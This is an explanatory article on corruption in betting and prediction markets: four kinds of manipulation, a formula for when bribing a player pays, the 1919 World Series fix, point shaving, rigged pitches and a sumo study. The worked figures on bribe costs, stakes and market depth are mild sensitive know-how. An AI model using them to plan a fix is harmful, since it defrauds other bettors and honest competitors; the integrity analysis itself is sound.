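# Manipulation and Insider Corruption in Betting and Prediction Markets

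## How a market on an outcome works and four ways to corrupt it

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts that pay according to the outcome of a future event, such as an election, a central bank's interest rate decision or a football match. Sports betting is older and typically uses a bookmaker instead of an exchange. Both produce prices or odds that outsiders read as a forecast. These depend on the money people stake, and someone with enough money, secret information or influence over the event can corrupt them. Gamblers have been fixing matches for well over a century, so sport has the fullest record of how such corruption works and what people have done to stop it.

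Markets on politics, war and asset prices have a shorter record and are growing fast. Monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion by April 2026, according to Dai, Jia and Yu's *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). Kalshi is a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain.

### What a contract pays and what its price means

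Traders on these exchanges buy and sell event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, by the law firm Dechert, gives the example of a trader who pays $0.75 for a contract on whether more than eight inches of snow will fall in New York City on a given day. If ten inches fall, the buyer collects $1, a profit of 25 cents, and the trader on the other side loses the 25 cents they put up.

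Someone has to decide whether ten inches fell. Settlement is the decision on which side of a contract won, and the payment that follows. The settlement source is the person, publication, instrument or price feed that the contract says will be used to determine the outcome.

Someone who thinks the event has a 60% chance expects to collect 60 cents per contract on average, so they expect to gain by buying at any lower price. People therefore read a price of $0.60 as a 60% chance, an example from the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). This figure is usually called the implied probability. Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump winning the presidency stood at about 62 cents on 17 October 2024, and the one on Kamala Harris at about 38, according to *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026). After the election, Trump's contract paid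 $1 and Harris's paid nothing.

The "no" side has a price too, and the two prices add up to about a dollar. Dubach explains in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) that on Polymarket, anyone holding one "yes" and one "no" can exchange the pair for $1 once the market has settled. If the pair cost 97 cents, anyone could buy both and keep the difference, and their buying would soon push the total back toward $1.

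A contract's price only approximates the probability of its outcome. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, compared prices from 23 million Kalshi sports trades with the actual results. Prices closely matched how often outcomes occurred in the middle of a contract's life but diverged sharply as the end approached.

A bookmaker's odds also imply a probability for each outcome, but they include the bookmaker's margin. Suppose two equal teams are both at American odds of −110, meaning that a bettor risks $110 to win $100. Each team then has an implied probability of 110/210, or 52.4%, and the two add up to 104.8%. The excess over 100% is the margin. Dividing each probability by the total removes it and gives each team a 50% chance.

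The larger difference is who sets the price. A bookmaker chooses the odds and takes the other side of every bet, so a fixer who wins takes the bookmaker's money. The bookmaker can shorten the odds, cap the stake or close the account. On an exchange, prices come from the traders' own offers to buy and sell. A fixer there takes other customers' money, and the exchange collects its fees whoever wins. American law also gives this distinction some weight. In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the United States regulator of derivatives, told the firms it regulates not to present event contracts in American-style odds, as Chepkova reported in *CFTC Tells Prediction Markets* (2026).

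### Why prices tend towards the truth, and what depth does

Suppose a contract trades at 60 cents and a trader has good reason to put the chance at 70%. She expects to make ten cents on each contract, so she buys. Her buying uses up the cheapest offers, and the price rises until nobody with money to spare thinks it is wrong enough to be worth a trade. Traders with bad judgement lose money to traders with good judgement and have less to trade with next time. The CFTC, in its notice *Prediction Markets* (2026), accordingly treats prices as a reflection of participants' aggregate beliefs. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that every market-based forecast of the 2024 presidential race was more accurate than every poll-based model, though that is only one race.

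How well the correction works depends on depth, which is how much people can buy or sell before the price moves noticeably. If 1,000 contracts are for sale at 60 cents, another 1,000 at 61 and another 1,000 at 62, someone who buys 3,000 pays an average of 61 cents, and the next buyer has to pay 63.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, used 173.7 million trades to estimate how much one-sided buying has accompanied a five-point price move. The median was $21,773, and it ranged from $5,171 in the most obscure fifth of markets to $56,927 in the most prominent fifth. These figures come from past trades in contracts where the effect was large enough to detect, so they are a rough guide to market depth, not a count of waiting orders.

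Depth also changes over a market's life. Dubach cites earlier work finding that price movement per dollar in the 2024 presidential market fell about tenfold as the market matured.

A thin market corrects slowly because a trader with better information can buy only a little before the price moves and the profit disappears. In a deep market, traders can earn more from their information, however they got it.

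### Four kinds of corruption

**Outcome fixing** is causing or preventing an event in order to win a bet on it, as when gamblers paid Chicago White Sox players to lose the 1919 World Series. The fixer's bets push the price towards the result he has arranged, so the price tends to end up accurate, though the event might have gone the other way without him. The people who took the other side of his bets lose money, and the fix also harms honest competitors and the public that thought it was watching a real contest.

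*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) shows that this accuracy can mean little. In its model, two people trade in turn on a contract and then cast the two votes that decide what it pays. Once the first has pushed the price above its starting point of 50 cents, her best vote is "yes", whatever she privately believes. If the second is likely enough to trade, she stops at a price that leaves him a share of the profit, which is 80 cents under one common pricing rule. He then drives the price to $1 and also votes "yes". The final price matches the outcome exactly because both traders voted the way they had bet.

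**Insider trading** is trading on information that is not public and that the trader had a duty to keep secret or no right to use. An example would be an official who knows of a secret military raid and buys the contract on it. That possibility drew attention to the bets on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Insider trading moves the price towards the truth sooner than it would otherwise get there, but the traders who sold to the insider lose money.

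**Price pushing** is trading to move the price and mislead people who read it as a forecast. A rich supporter might buy a candidate's contracts so that newspapers report the candidate as ahead. The price is wrong for as long as the push lasts. If the price recovers, the pusher loses money to the people who traded against him, but readers who acted on the false price lose something too. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated a large trader with a mistaken valuation among smaller traders. The price shifted temporarily, in proportion to the large trader's share of the capital, and the shift lasted longer when the other traders used the price as a guide.

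**Settlement tampering** is interfering with the record, vote or number that determines a contract's payout. The best-measured case is Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, in which some traders evidently moved the price of Bitcoin itself in the closing seconds. After tampering, the contract's price matches an official result that is wrong. Traders who held what should have been the winning side lose, as does anyone else who relies on the record.

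Manipulating the measurement can be hard to distinguish from fixing the outcome. Those late trades did move Bitcoin's price, if only for seconds, so whether they changed the event or its measurement depends on what one takes the contract to be about.

An insider or a fixer can improve the forecast while doing harm, and some people conclude that markets should welcome insiders. Jindra and Golemac (2026), in *Should Prediction Markets Allow Trading On Nonpublic Info?*, set out both sides. Prices become informative because people with knowledge trade, so excluding insiders makes prices less accurate. But people who keep losing to insiders stop trading, which reduces market depth and makes prices less accurate when no insider is trading. An insider with a position may also be tempted to become a fixer by delaying an announcement or changing a decision so that the bet wins.

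The second argument looks stronger for markets of this sort. On the evening before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize announcement, the implied probability for the winner, María Corina Machado, rose from 3.6% to over 70% in ninety minutes. If that was a leak, the public gained only a few hours' notice of the result.

### When a fix pays

A fixer who does the sums before he bribes anyone will go ahead if

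N(q − p) − B − dF > 0

Here N is the number of $1 contracts he buys, p is the average price he pays for each, and q is the chance of winning with the fix in place. B is the bribe, d is the chance of being caught, and F is the penalty in dollars. Each contract costs him p and returns q on average, so the first term is his expected winnings. The other two terms are what the fix costs him.

Suppose he buys 100,000 contracts at an average of 30 cents on a team that now has a 90% chance of winning. His expected gain is 100,000 × (0.90 − 0.30), or $60,000. The bribe costs $20,000, and a 5% chance of a penalty worth $200,000 costs him another $10,000 on average, so his expected profit is $30,000.

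The formula assumes that the fixer keeps his winnings if caught and does not mind risk. Rodenberg, in a presentation on sports bribery, includes both complications in the athlete's side of the bargain. The athlete gains only if the fix works and goes undetected, and must weigh that gain against fines and the loss of reputation. An athlete with more to lose asks for a larger bribe, so a ban on players raises the fixer's B. In *Say It Ain't So*, Forrest, McHale and McAuley used the same kind of calculation to identify the events most open to corruption, and found that the cases already exposed in sport broadly fitted this analysis.

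Market depth affects the fixer's profit through p, the average price he pays. Suppose the contract started at 20 cents and every 10,000 contracts pushed the price up by two cents. Buying 100,000 contracts then moved the price from 20 to 40 cents, for an average of 30. If the market were five times thinner, every 10,000 contracts would move the price by ten cents. The fixer should stop buying when the price reaches 90 cents, since beyond that he would pay more than a contract is worth. He would reach that price after 70,000 contracts, at an average of 55 cents. His expected gain would be $24,500 and his costs would still be $30,000, so the fix would have an expected loss however many contracts he bought.

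If the price starts at p₀ and rises by k per contract, he can make at most (q − p₀)²/(2k) before costs. With these numbers, the fix is no longer profitable once buying 10,000 contracts moves the price by more than about eight cents.

In the deeper market he could buy far more than 100,000 contracts, limited by how much attention he was willing to attract. A large bet also stands out less among many others. *Integrity at Stake* (2026), a study of football betting, links high liquidity to a lower chance of detection. Depth therefore lowers both p and d.

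Each safeguard changes one or more of these terms. Integrity monitoring, the systematic watching of bets, odds and traders for signs of corruption, raises d. Bans, prison and confiscation raise F. Better pay for players raises B, and so does any contest in which a fixer would have to bribe several people. A contract that depends on one person's decision has the opposite effect, since a single bribe can bring q close to 1. The CFTC flagged such contracts in a 2026 advisory, according to the National Law Review.

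A bookmaker who suspects a fix can raise p by shortening the odds. A position limit restricts N. Smart and colleagues mention a $3,500 cap per trader on PredictIt, a smaller exchange. At 30 cents, that buys about 11,700 contracts with an expected gain of $7,000, which does not cover the bribe.

The insider's calculation is simpler because there is no bribe to pay and q is near 1, which leaves only N, p, d and F to work with. For the tamperer, B is the cost of changing the record. A settlement rule that averages a price over a minute, instead of taking it at one instant, raises that cost.

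Price pushing does not fit the condition, because the pusher's reward comes from outside the market and he may be willing to lose money in it. Thin depth hurts the fixer but makes price pushing cheaper, although few people see an obscure market's price. Ibrahim and Zaki divided the typical cost of a five-point move by the share of such moves that news articles quoted within a week, and got $0.7 million to $1 million per quoted move for both obscure and prominent markets. This is an upper estimate, because the pusher can still sell the contracts he holds, and it is small compared with what political campaigns, industry groups and governments routinely spend on persuasion.

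## The 1919 World Series

The World Series decides the championship of major-league baseball in the United States. In 1919 the Chicago White Sox, champions of the American League, played the Cincinnati Reds, champions of the National League, in a best-of-nine series. The White Sox started as favourites but lost five games to three. A year later three of their players admitted to a grand jury that they had agreed to lose in return for gamblers' money. Baseball responded by giving a single commissioner the power to expel players regardless of what a court decided.

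Lamb's *The Black Sox Scandal* traces fixed baseball games back to at least 1865. Fixing became rare after four Louisville players were expelled for it in 1877. According to *Hal Chase and the Black Sox Scandal* (Lamb, 2023), it returned around 1917, when the First World War closed many racetracks and curtailed boxing, and professional gamblers moved to baseball. Lamb is a retired prosecutor who writes for the Society for American Baseball Research, whose members have corrected much of the older account of the scandal.

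By then, d (the chance of being caught) and F (the penalty) in the fixer's condition both looked close to zero. Christy Mathewson, the manager of the Reds, had suspended his first baseman Hal Chase in 1918 on suspicion of throwing games. The president of the National League heard the case in January 1919, found no proof and reinstated Chase, and the New York Giants promptly signed him. Lamb knows of no evidence that this ruling inspired the White Sox players, but he thinks they saw the fix as low-risk and high-reward. Eddie Cicotte, the team's best pitcher, told the grand jury that the players envied the $10,000 payments some Chicago Cubs had reportedly received for losing the 1918 Series.

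### Two groups of gamblers

Cicotte and the first baseman, Chick Gandil, looked for money in two places. In Boston, around 19 September, they spoke to Joseph "Sport" Sullivan, a well-known bookmaker and an old friend of Gandil's. Gandil said in the 1950s that Sullivan had suggested the fix, but according to SABR's *Eight Myths Out*, the players approached Sullivan first. They asked for $80,000 in advance, according to SABR's *Sport Sullivan*. Sullivan did not have that much cash, so he went to Arnold Rothstein, a New York gambler who financed other people's schemes.

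In New York the players also talked to Bill Burns, a former pitcher who had become a gambler. Cicotte told Burns that the whole fix would cost $100,000. According to SABR's *Eddie Cicotte*, he wanted at least $10,000 for himself. Burns and his friend Billy Maharg approached gamblers in Philadelphia and then Rothstein, who turned them down. Abe Attell, a former boxing champion who sometimes worked as Rothstein's bodyguard, then told Burns that Rothstein had changed his mind. On the eve of the first game, Attell's group promised the players $20,000 after each defeat, or $100,000 for the five defeats that would lose the Series.

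Eight players joined or knew of the plot: Gandil, Cicotte, the pitcher Lefty Williams, the outfielders Joe Jackson and Happy Felsch, the shortstop Swede Risberg, the third baseman Buck Weaver and a reserve, Fred McMullin. The plot depended most on having two starting pitchers, because one could hardly lose five games by himself. Cicotte and Williams took all five defeats. Cicotte insisted on being paid his $10,000 before the team left Chicago, and found the money under his hotel pillow.

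Rothstein's part remains in dispute. At a Chicago hotel, the players met two gamblers who gave their names as Sullivan and Brown. Lamb (2010), in *A Black Sox Mystery*, thinks Brown was Nat Evans, Rothstein's partner in several casinos, but that identification rests on a 1959 biography of Rothstein and on Attell, an unreliable witness. Rothstein swore to the grand jury that he had nothing to do with the fix (NY1920, *Arnold Rothstein proclaims his innocence in baseball gambling scandal*, 2020), and prosecutors never charged him.

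Lamb's main argument against Rothstein is that nobody else was known to have so much cash readily available. He estimates that Rothstein spent about $80,000, roughly half of it after the fourth game, but calls his conclusions "informed guesswork". Rothstein probably paid for the fix, but the players had thought of it before he was involved, and Attell may simply have used his name.

Contract cards now at the National Baseball Hall of Fame are evidence against the popular explanation that the stinginess of the team's owner, Charles Comiskey, led to the fix. The White Sox began 1919 with a payroll of $88,461, more than $11,500 above that of the Reds, and several of the eight were among the best-paid players in their positions. Defence lawyers blamed Comiskey in 1921, and Eliot Asinof made his stinginess the theme of the 1963 book *Eight Men Out*, later adapted into a film. Asinof's story that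 Comiskey cheated Cicotte of a $10,000 bonus has no basis, according to SABR.

The players may still have felt underpaid, though SABR's *How Cheap was Charles Comiskey?* (2019) calls the financial details murky. A rule in their contracts stopped them from moving to another team for more money, which held salaries down throughout baseball. Because players on the other fifteen teams worked under the same rule, it can help explain why bribes tempted ballplayers in general but does little to explain why this team threw the Series.

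### Missed payments and lost games

Cicotte's second pitch of the first game, on 1 October, hit the Reds' first batter in the back. Many accounts treat this as a signal to the gamblers. Pomrenke's *October 1, 1919* finds little evidence for that, and Cicotte testified that he had meant to walk the batter and got nervous. The game turned in the fourth inning, on a ground ball that should have given Chicago two outs and ended the Reds' turn at bat. Cicotte threw low to second base, Risberg hesitated before throwing to first, and the batter was safe by half a step. The Reds then got five hits in a row and won 9–1.

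Attell did not pay the $20,000. The players lost the second game anyway, 4–2, after Williams lost control of his pitches in one inning. By then Attell's group owed them $40,000, but Burns brought them only $10,000. Gandil assured Burns and Maharg that the team would lose the third game too. The two men bet everything they had on a loss and were ruined when Dickie Kerr, a pitcher outside the plot, beat the Reds 3–0.

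Gandil may have double-crossed the gamblers. He got the hit that decided the game, and he refused when Burns asked him to resume the arrangement. But Jackson later told reporters that the conspirators had tried to lose and that Kerr had pitched too well.

Neither side can enforce a fix of this kind. Once a gambler has collected on a defeat, his only reason to pay the players is that he wants another one, and if he doesn't pay, their only remedy is to win. Payment by instalments should have protected both sides, but the gamblers did not keep up the payments. Cicotte's demand for money in advance was better protection, and Felsch told a reporter that he admired him for it.

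The other group of gamblers seems to have kept the plot going. Chicago lost the fourth game 2–0, mainly because of two bad fielding errors by Cicotte, who otherwise pitched well. Around this time Williams gave Jackson $5,000 of the $20,000 that Gandil had promised him. Chicago lost the fifth game 5–0 during a streak of 26 scoreless innings, then won the next two. In the eighth game Williams was taken out in the first inning, and the Reds won 10–5 to take the title. In *Eight Men Out* a hired thug threatens Williams beforehand. Asinof later admitted that he had invented the thug, on his publisher's advice, to catch anyone who copied his book.

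Cicotte, Jackson and Williams told the grand jury that they had taken the money and then played to win. The evidence for the agreement and the payments is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any particular error was deliberate. The honest players also failed to hit during the team's long stretch without a run.

### What the odds did

Braig (2019), in *Don’t Believe the Dope*, checked newspapers from the time and found that in most places the odds did not collapse just before the first game. In the usual account, they collapsed after word of the fix leaked. Lamb writes that a late surge of money made the Reds slight favourites, Pomrenke describes a rush to bet on them, and the National Baseball Hall of Fame's *A ticket fix* says the White Sox became underdogs.

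The newspapers usually gave a favourite's odds as winnings to stake. At 5 to 7, for example, a bettor risked $7 to win $5, which implies a probability of 7/12, or 58.3%. The table gives some of the odds Braig collected on the result of the whole Series.

| When | Where | Favourite and odds | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | Chicago | White Sox, 4 to 5 | 55.6% |
| 29 September | Chicago | White Sox, 13 to 20 | 60.6% |
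| Morning of the first game | Cincinnati | White Sox, 5 to 7 | 58.3% |
| After the first game | Cincinnati | Reds, 5 to 6 | 54.5% |
| Before the third game | Cincinnati | Reds, 5 to 9 | 64.3% |
| After the fourth game | New York | Reds, 1 to 6 | 85.7% |

The White Sox were modest favourites until they started losing, and the odds then moved as they would have in an honest Series. The odds in New York did slip towards the Reds on 30 September, which the *New York Times* attributed to a report that Cicotte had a sore arm. Asinof thought gamblers had spread the report as a cover story, but Braig points out that such a rumour would have hurt the people who knew of the fix. They wanted to bet on the Reds, and the rumour would have worsened their odds. Mathewson, by then a newspaper columnist, had also warned readers two days earlier against relying on Cicotte.

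Braig found one real oddity, at James O'Leary's betting house near the White Sox ballpark. On 30 September O'Leary took more money on the Reds than on the home team, much of it from out of town. The *Chicago Tribune* gave his odds as 5 to 4 on the White Sox and 5 to 6 on the Reds. Braig takes the first number as the winnings, which makes the Reds favourites, with an implied 54.5% chance of winning against 44.4% for the White Sox. These add up to 99%, so O'Leary would have had no margin.

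If the first number is the stake, the White Sox were still favourites at 55.6%, the Reds were at 45.5%, and the two add up to an ordinary 101%. This reading also fits the *Tribune*'s remark that the change had brought the Reds nearer to even money. On either reading, the White Sox's price at O'Leary's fell at least five points from the 60.6% quoted in Chicago the day before.

Nobody has identified the bettors behind that money, and a tip about Cicotte's form was also going round the neighbourhood. If some of them did know of the fix, their bets made O'Leary's odds a better forecast of the winner than the odds in Cincinnati. But the fixed games no longer showed which team was better, which is what most people who followed the Series wanted to know. The odds in Cincinnati pointed to the wrong winner because they still reflected an honest comparison of the two teams, and accurate odds would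 have reflected only how well the bribes were working.

The size of the fixers' own bets is unknown, but the fixer's condition gives an estimate of how much they needed to bet. At 7 to 5 against the Reds, a bet that would pay out $1 cost about 42 cents. If the plot raised the Reds' chance to 90%, the fixers needed bets that would pay out about $166,000, at a cost of about $69,000, to break even on average after $80,000 in bribes. SABR credits Sullivan with nearly $30,000 of bets in Chicago, and a Boston reporter put Attell's winnings on the first two games at about $10,000. Meanwhile, $25,000 from the Chicago Board of Trade was offered to anyone who would back the Reds, with no reported takers. Either the fixers had placed most of their money in other cities, or they had less of it than is commonly believed.

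### Who knew

Comiskey admitted in 1930 that reports of the fix had reached him before any game was played. According to SABR's *Which Manager Knew First That the 1919 World Series Was Fixed?*, he passed a tip from the gambler Mont Tennes to the team's manager before the second game. After the Series his officials questioned gamblers in St. Louis, and in December two of the gamblers gave him the details. Comiskey then kept quiet and signed seven of the eight players for 1920, four of them with large pay rises. Attendance and the club's revenue soared. Ban Johnson, the president of the American League, gathered his own evidence and did not publish it either.

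Hugh Fullerton, a sportswriter for the *Chicago Herald and Examiner*, came closest to exposing the plot at the time. The day after the Series ended, he questioned how the White Sox had played and predicted that seven of them would not return. In December he named Rothstein in the *New York World*, but conceded there was no legal proof. Other sportswriters treated him as a bad loser because he had predicted a Chicago win, and baseball's own press attacked him.

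Later accounts add that Fullerton had warned newspapers before the first game, and Pomrenke accepts a version of this. Braig found no such claim from Fullerton before 1935. He also found a column of 6 October 1919 in which Fullerton mentioned rumours of a fix and said that nobody could fix the Series. Fullerton deserves credit for pursuing the story, but the evidence that he expected the fix is weak.

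Some people heard about the fix and bet on it. Chase reputedly won $40,000 that way while touring with the Giants. No bookmaker or league monitored the betting for the sport, as specialist firms do now, and prosecutors had little to charge such a bettor with. Lamb (2015), in *Jury Nullification and the Not Guilty Verdicts in the Black Sox Case*, explains that Illinois had no statute against corrupting a sporting event. Prosecutors had to charge conspiracy to commit fraud, which required an agreement between the accused. Someone who had only heard a rumour and backed the Reds had made no such agreement. Prosecutors did charge Chase with conspiracy, but could not get him extradited from California and eventually dropped the case.

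### The grand jury and the acquittal

The scandal broke because a Chicago grand jury began investigating a different game in September 1920, a suspicious match between the Cubs and the Philadelphia Phillies. Johnson and others pressed the jury to look at the World Series, and jurors and lawyers leaked to the newspapers. On 27 September Maharg told a Philadelphia paper that the White Sox had thrown three games. Cicotte and Jackson confessed to the grand jury the next day and Williams the day after that, while Felsch admitted his part to a reporter. The grand jury indicted all eight players and five gamblers.

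New prosecutors took office after the November election and found evidence missing, including the transcripts of the confessions. Stenographers made new transcripts from their notes, and a lawyer read them to the jury. The theft, which many later accounts blame for the result of the trial, hurt the prosecution less than a rule of evidence did. A confession counted only against the person who had made it, so the judge had every other name replaced with "Mr. Blank", and parts of the text stopped making sense.

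Prosecutors also had few gamblers to put on trial. Sullivan never appeared and Attell fought off extradition. Burns testified for the prosecution in return for immunity, and Maharg, whom the grand jury had not indicted, backed up his account. Of the gamblers who had dealt with the players, only David Zelcer, an associate of Attell's, stood trial. The case against the three players who had confessed was still strong, because agreeing to the fix was a crime in Illinois whether or not they went through with it. On 2 August 1921 the jury acquitted every defendant after deliberating for less than three hours.

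Lamb argues that the jurors ignored the law because they liked the players. The jurors cheered with the defendants in the courtroom and joined their party at a restaurant afterwards. His inference is reasonable, but one juror told reporters that the case was weak and that Burns had made a poor impression, and the judge called the verdict just. The foreman later recalled that no testimony had influenced the jury more than the club secretary's account of the club's 1920 revenue. Comiskey, the victim the jury heard most about, had become richer, which weakened the claim that he had been defrauded. The indictment also listed people who had bet on the White Sox, but they played little part in the trial.

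### A penalty that needed no conviction

Baseball's owners had already hired Kenesaw Mountain Landis, a federal judge, as the first commissioner in November 1920, replacing the three-man commission that had governed the sport. Landis accepted only on condition that he have sole and nearly unlimited authority. The day after the acquittal he barred all eight players from professional baseball for life, in a statement that began "Regardless of the verdict of juries". The ban covered any player who threw a game, promised to throw one, or sat in on the planning and did not promptly tell his club.

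Landis's appointment as commissioner changed the fixer's condition partly by raising d, the chance that someone discovers the fix multiplied by the chance that somebody then punishes it. Before Landis, the second chance was tiny. The person best placed to act in 1919 was an owner who made money by keeping quiet, and a jury later acquitted men who had confessed. A commissioner who did not depend on one team's gate receipts had less reason to look away, and he could act on evidence that a jury had rejected.

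The penalty F also grew. The maximum sentence for the players was five years in prison and a $2,000 fine. A lifetime ban also ended a player's career, and Jackson's lawsuit suggests what that was worth. In 1924 a Milwaukee jury awarded him $16,711 for the 1921 and 1922 seasons, or more than $8,000 a year, although the judge threw out the award because Jackson had lied under oath. If a player like him expected five more seasons at $8,000 and saw an even chance of a ban, the ban would cost him $20,000 on average, the full amount Gandil had promised Jackson. He would need more than that to sell a game, so the bribe B also rises.

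Landis's rule about silence also raised the chance of discovery, since any player a fixer approached now risked his career by saying nothing. Under the rule, Weaver received the same ban as Gandil for attending the planning meetings and keeping quiet. He always denied taking money, and the trial judge thought the evidence against him too thin to support a conviction. But because Landis required players to report promptly, the rule gave a player who had kept quiet for a week a reason to stay quiet.

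The best-known dispute about the bans is whether Jackson was guilty. His defenders note that he batted .375, the highest average in the Series, and that he attended no meeting with the gamblers. Lamb (2019), in *An Ever-Changing Story*, contrasts this with his confession that he had joined the conspiracy and accepted $5,000. Jackson later claimed to have known nothing of the fix until the Series was over, and at the Milwaukee trial he denied more than 100 times that he had made the statements in the transcript of his earlier testimony. His hitting may well show that he played honestly, but he had still promised to lose, which was enough for a ban under Landis's rule.

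The bans did little to the gamblers. Ushers and police could keep Sullivan out of ballparks, and Johnson had him removed from Yankee Stadium in 1926, but Rothstein had no career in baseball for Landis to end. Bans work better against corrupt players than against the people who bribe them, because players have positions to lose.

### Whether the bans ended fixing

Lamb writes that game-fixing "virtually disappeared" from the major leagues after the bans. Allardice (2016) argues in *‘Playing Rotten, It Ain’t That Hard To Do’* that the same White Sox players went on to throw games in 1920, before the bans, when Comiskey knew about them and had done nothing.

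But the bans coincided with other changes. By Lamb's own account, fixing had been rare for forty years until the war drove gamblers to baseball, and the return of racing and boxing would have drawn some of them away again whatever Landis did. Illinois and other states also passed laws against corrupting sport, and the Illinois law took effect in July 1922. Successful fixes also leave no record, so the number discovered is a lower limit. The bans probably helped a good deal, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the other changes.

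The lifetime bans that followed the 1919 Series did not stop people in baseball from betting on the sport. In 1989 Pete Rose, one of its greatest hitters, accepted a permanent ban after investigators concluded that he had repeatedly bet on his own team as a player and manager. In more recent cases, pitchers have allegedly rigged single pitches rather than a whole Series.

Rose died while still on the list, and his family asked baseball to remove him. In MLB's *Major League Baseball issues policy decision on permanent ineligibility status after death* (2025), Commissioner Rob Manfred ruled that a permanent ban ends at death. The decision covered 17 dead men, including all eight White Sox players. Manfred reasoned that a dead man cannot threaten the integrity of the game and that a lifetime ban already deters as much as any penalty can. A Hall of Fame committee can consider Rose and Jackson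 in December 2027, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

The ruling barely changes the penalty for a living player, who still loses his career and income for as long as he could have used them. F is slightly smaller only for players good enough to expect a place in the Hall of Fame, and they usually have the most salary to lose.

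## Fixing part of a game: college basketball and baseball pitches

Fixing the 1919 World Series required losing five games, with the help of two starting pitchers. Bookmakers now also take bets on smaller things, such as the margin of a basketball win or whether a single pitch will miss the strike zone. A player can fix one of these for a gambler even if his team wins.

### The points spread

When a strong basketball team meets a weak one, few people want to bet on the weak team to win, so bookmakers take bets on the margin. The points spread is the margin that the favourite has to beat. In KSUT's radio interview *Economist Claims to Have Evidence of Point Shaving* (2006), the presenter imagines that Hawksley is a 9.5-point favourite over Darwin. A bet on Hawksley pays if Hawksley wins by ten or more points, and a bet on Darwin pays otherwise. The bookmaker picks the spread to make the two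 about equally likely and usually offers both at −110, so a bettor has to be right 52.4% of the time to break even.

Suppose a gambler bets on Darwin and pays a Hawksley player to hold the margin down. The player misses a couple of shots, Hawksley wins by five, and the gambler collects. This is called point shaving. The player gives up much less than Cicotte did, because his team still wins, so he may accept a smaller bribe. A favourite that wins by five also attracts less suspicion than one that loses.

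But one player can shift the margin only slightly. Final margins in college basketball vary around the spread with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If a corrupt player makes his team four points worse, the chance that it misses the spread rises from 50% to only about 64%. To recover a $20,000 bribe on average at −110, the gambler would have to stake about $89,000. Bribing a second player would improve the gambler's chance of winning, but it would add to his expenses and create another possible witness.

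### Bets that one person can decide

A proposition bet, or prop bet, is a bet on something other than the result, usually one player's performance. Some prop bets concern a single play, such as whether a particular baseball pitch will be a ball or a strike, or how fast it will be. A pitch that misses the strike zone counts as a "ball" if the batter does not swing at it. A pitcher can therefore fix a bet on a ball by bouncing the pitch in front of home plate, and the fix fails only if the batter swings.

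In the case against the Cleveland pitchers described below, one bettor won on about seven in eight rigged pitches. With that win rate and even odds, a gambler could recover a $20,000 bribe with a stake of about $27,000, less than a third of the stake needed on the basketball game. Throwing one ball at the start of a batter's turn also rarely affects who wins, so the pitcher gives up almost nothing.

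Gamblers can raise the payout further with a parlay, a single bet on several outcomes that pays only if all of them happen. A parlay on two even-money bets pays about four times the stake, while a single even-money bet pays twice the stake. A gambler who already knows one of the two results gets the longer odds but takes a risk only on the other.

### Looking for fixes in the scores

Bookmakers publish a spread for thousands of games a year, so economists can compare teams' expected winning margins with their actual ones. In *Point Shaving* (2006), Wolfers compared them for 44,120 games played between 1989 and 2005 in Division I, the top level of American college sport. He concentrated on strong favourites, the teams expected to win by 12 points or more, because they have the most room to win and still miss the spread.

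If results fall evenly on either side of the spread, a team favoured by 14 should win by 1 to 13 points about as often as by 15 to 27. A corrupt team has a reason to win by 12 instead of 16, but no reason to lose. Wolfers found that strong favourites won by less than the spread more often than this even pattern predicts. From the number of extra narrow wins, he estimated that about 6% of strong favourites had been willing to shave points. Strong favourites played in about a fifth of all games, so this comes to roughly 1% of games, or about 28 a season in his sample.

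*Widespread corruption in sports gambling* describes the estimate as "at least 1%", since players can also corrupt a game in ways this test would miss. A survey gave Wolfers some support, as 8 of 388 players said they had taken money to play badly or knew of a teammate who had. He told KSUT that his method could not identify any particular game or team.

The estimate assumes that honest results fall symmetrically around the spread, which may not be true in basketball. A team that is 16 points ahead with three minutes left will hold the ball, avoid risks and rest its best players, because it cares about winning and not about the margin, so its lead tends to shrink. The bookmaker only needs a spread that splits the results in half, and the two halves can have different shapes, with many narrow misses on one side and some very lopsided wins on the other.

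Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, checked whether the pattern disappeared in games where they considered a fix implausible. They looked at games in which the spread rose before tip-off. Gamblers who know that a favourite will shave points bet on the underdog, which pushes the spread down, so a rise is a sign that nobody has fixed the game. They also looked at games for which bookmakers had set no spread, where a fixer had nothing to bet on. They found similar patterns in these games and concluded that efforts to win explain the data better than bribery does.

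This is a strong reply, because bribery cannot explain a surplus of narrow wins in games without a betting line. Some point shaving is still possible, since a few dozen fixed games would barely show in a sample of this size. *Failing to Cover*, a later study, found two peaks in the results, with some favourites winning by too little and some underdogs losing by too much, and concluded that this is consistent with point shaving. But its evidence is again the distribution of scores, which points to bribery only if honest play cannot produce the same pattern.

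### A sharper test from sumo

Mark Duggan and Steven Levitt found a better way to separate corruption from honest effort by studying sumo, where the incentive to cheat appears at a known moment. Wrestlers in Japan's top divisions fight 15 bouts in each tournament. Those who win at least eight usually rise in the ranking, and those who win fewer fall. In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Duggan and Levitt (2002) calculated that the eighth win was worth about 11 places, compared with about three for any other win. A wrestler with seven wins on the last day therefore needs the bout much more than an opponent who already has eight. Both can gain if the opponent loses on purpose in exchange for a win later.

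"Winning Isn't Everything: Corruption in Sumo Wrestling" analysed about 32,000 bouts from 1989 to 2000. About 26% of wrestlers finished a tournament with exactly eight wins and only 12% with exactly seven, when chance alone would put each figure near 20%. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win to reach eight got it about 25 percentage points more often than their records predicted.

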